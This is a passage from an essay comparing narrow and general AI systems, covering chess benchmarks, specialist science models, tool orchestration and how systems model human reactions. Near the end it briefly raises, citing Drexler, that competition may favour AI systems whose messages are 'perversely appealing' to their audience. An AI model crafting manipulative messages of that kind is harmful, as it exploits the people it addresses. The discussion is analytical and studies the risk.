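Chess is the clearest case of narrow systems winning. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays about as well as an average human player. Some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* reports that Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, easily beats a random player even with a tenth of a millisecond per move. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) says that specialised engines would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

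General models have probably improved at chess since the earliest of these tests. OpenAI's o3, the best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), reached a rating of about 758. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a rating of 1869 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on another leaderboard, but ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable. Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more.

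Much of the gap comes from training, not from the design of language models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, compared with about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Schultz and colleagues, who combined a language model with search, improving its play in four board games and bringing it to grandmaster level in chess. The model examined far fewer positions than engines usually do, closer to the number a human player considers.

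Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved the accuracy of protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one task. They expect a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse. That is plausible, but their paper doesn't compare AlphaFold with a general system that had the same data and computing power, so AlphaFold's success shows only how good a specialist can be. Weather forecasting offers specialists a similar opportunity, because people's reactions to a forecast don't change whether it rains tomorrow.

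Specialised language models have a weaker record. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions from real scientific experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science models 25.0 percent. The groups also differed in size and training, so specialisation may not explain the gap. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), a general model with 7 billion parameters typically beat both a chemistry model twice its size and a cosmology model, even in their own fields.

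A system specialised by type of output, rather than by subject, did better in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026). The study compared 19 language models with Jev, which TypeSafe AI designed to make structured decisions and not to write text. Jev came close to the leading models on three tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. On MathQA, a test of mathematical reasoning, it finished behind all 19 models and scored 17.7 points below their median.

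A single model can also perform worse when it has to handle a broader range of tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on tests of separate domains with their scores as general agents. Most scored 10 to 30 percent lower as general agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on reasoning tasks fell by more than 60 percent. A company with only one kind of task may therefore get better results from a general model by limiting what it has to handle.

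A cleaner experiment would give a specialist and a general model of the same size the same specialised training. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples of an engineering problem, but leaves that comparison for future work. It is therefore still unknown whether training on a single domain has any advantage over fine-tuning a general model.

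The table sorts the main results by whether people's behaviour affects the task. The last two rows come from Oh and Gobet's experiments with models of human choices.

| Task | Role of people's behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The opponent reacts, but a strong player needs no model of the opponent | Specialised engines far ahead |
| Protein structure | None | A specialist set the standard, without a general rival |
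| Science questions | None | General models ahead |
| Familiar psychology experiments | The system has to predict people's choices | A small fine-tuned model almost equals a large one |
| New psychology experiments | The system has to predict people's choices | Only 3 of 14 fine-tuned models beat a general one |

To predict whether a narrow system will win, it helps more to know whether new cases resemble the ones it was built or trained for than whether people react. Narrow systems both win and lose at tasks where nobody reacts, and they can predict people well in familiar kinds of experiments. The rules of chess never change, but a new experiment may require knowledge that no earlier one did. People who react still put narrow systems at a disadvantage, because they keep creating new cases as they adapt. None of these comparisons measured that effect, since nobody had time to adapt to the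 systems being tested.

Games that reward reading other players could be a better test. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes contests in poker and Werewolf, a game of social deduction. But the contests are between general models, so they don't show how a narrow system would do.

### Who models the people?

A general system doesn't have to beat Stockfish at chess if it can run Stockfish. In this arrangement, narrow tools do much of the work, while the general system decides which tool to use, what input to give it and how to use the output. Drexler's services and the ensemble hypothesis both suggest a similar arrangement.

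The general system has to detect when a tool is better than it is. Gwern recounts the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for tactical errors. Later, players left most of the play to the engines but still improved the results by choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. A general AI system could likewise make results worse by overruling a better tool, and current language models tend to overestimate their own chances of success.

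The general system also has to model people. When a patient asks about her risk of a stroke, a narrow calculator can return 20 percent without predicting what she will do with that number. A general assistant explaining the number has to consider whether she will start taking her tablets or give up treatment. In Drexler's proposal, a separate service would predict what people approve and disapprove of, based on sources such as news, fiction, law and advice columns. Many other services could consult it and share the work of building and running it. But predicting approval is only part of the modelling needed, because a patient may approve of an honest forecast and still give up treatment after reading it.

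Whoever sets the tools' tasks then has much of the influence, even if the tools do most of the computing. Gwern's argument about speed suggests that people will increasingly leave such decisions to AI systems. Drexler expects this for tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, but not for strategic ones, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Neither measures how much control people give up in practice. Narrow systems can also change people's behaviour without representing this effect, as the simulated news service did.

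Competition sometimes favours systems that model people well. Drexler warns that it may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", and a system that understands its audience should be better at writing them. In other cases, competition favours systems that ignore people's reactions. When the navigation app finds the back street, its first user crosses the town in about 42 minutes while everyone else takes 65. A rival app that predicted the congestion and left the street off its map would lose customers, although its advice would be better for the town.

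A narrow system can therefore gain a larger share of the work by skipping this modelling, as long as other people bear the consequences. The town could close the back street to through traffic. But to decide which streets to close, its planners would have to predict how drivers will respond to the app, which is the modelling the app's makers avoided.
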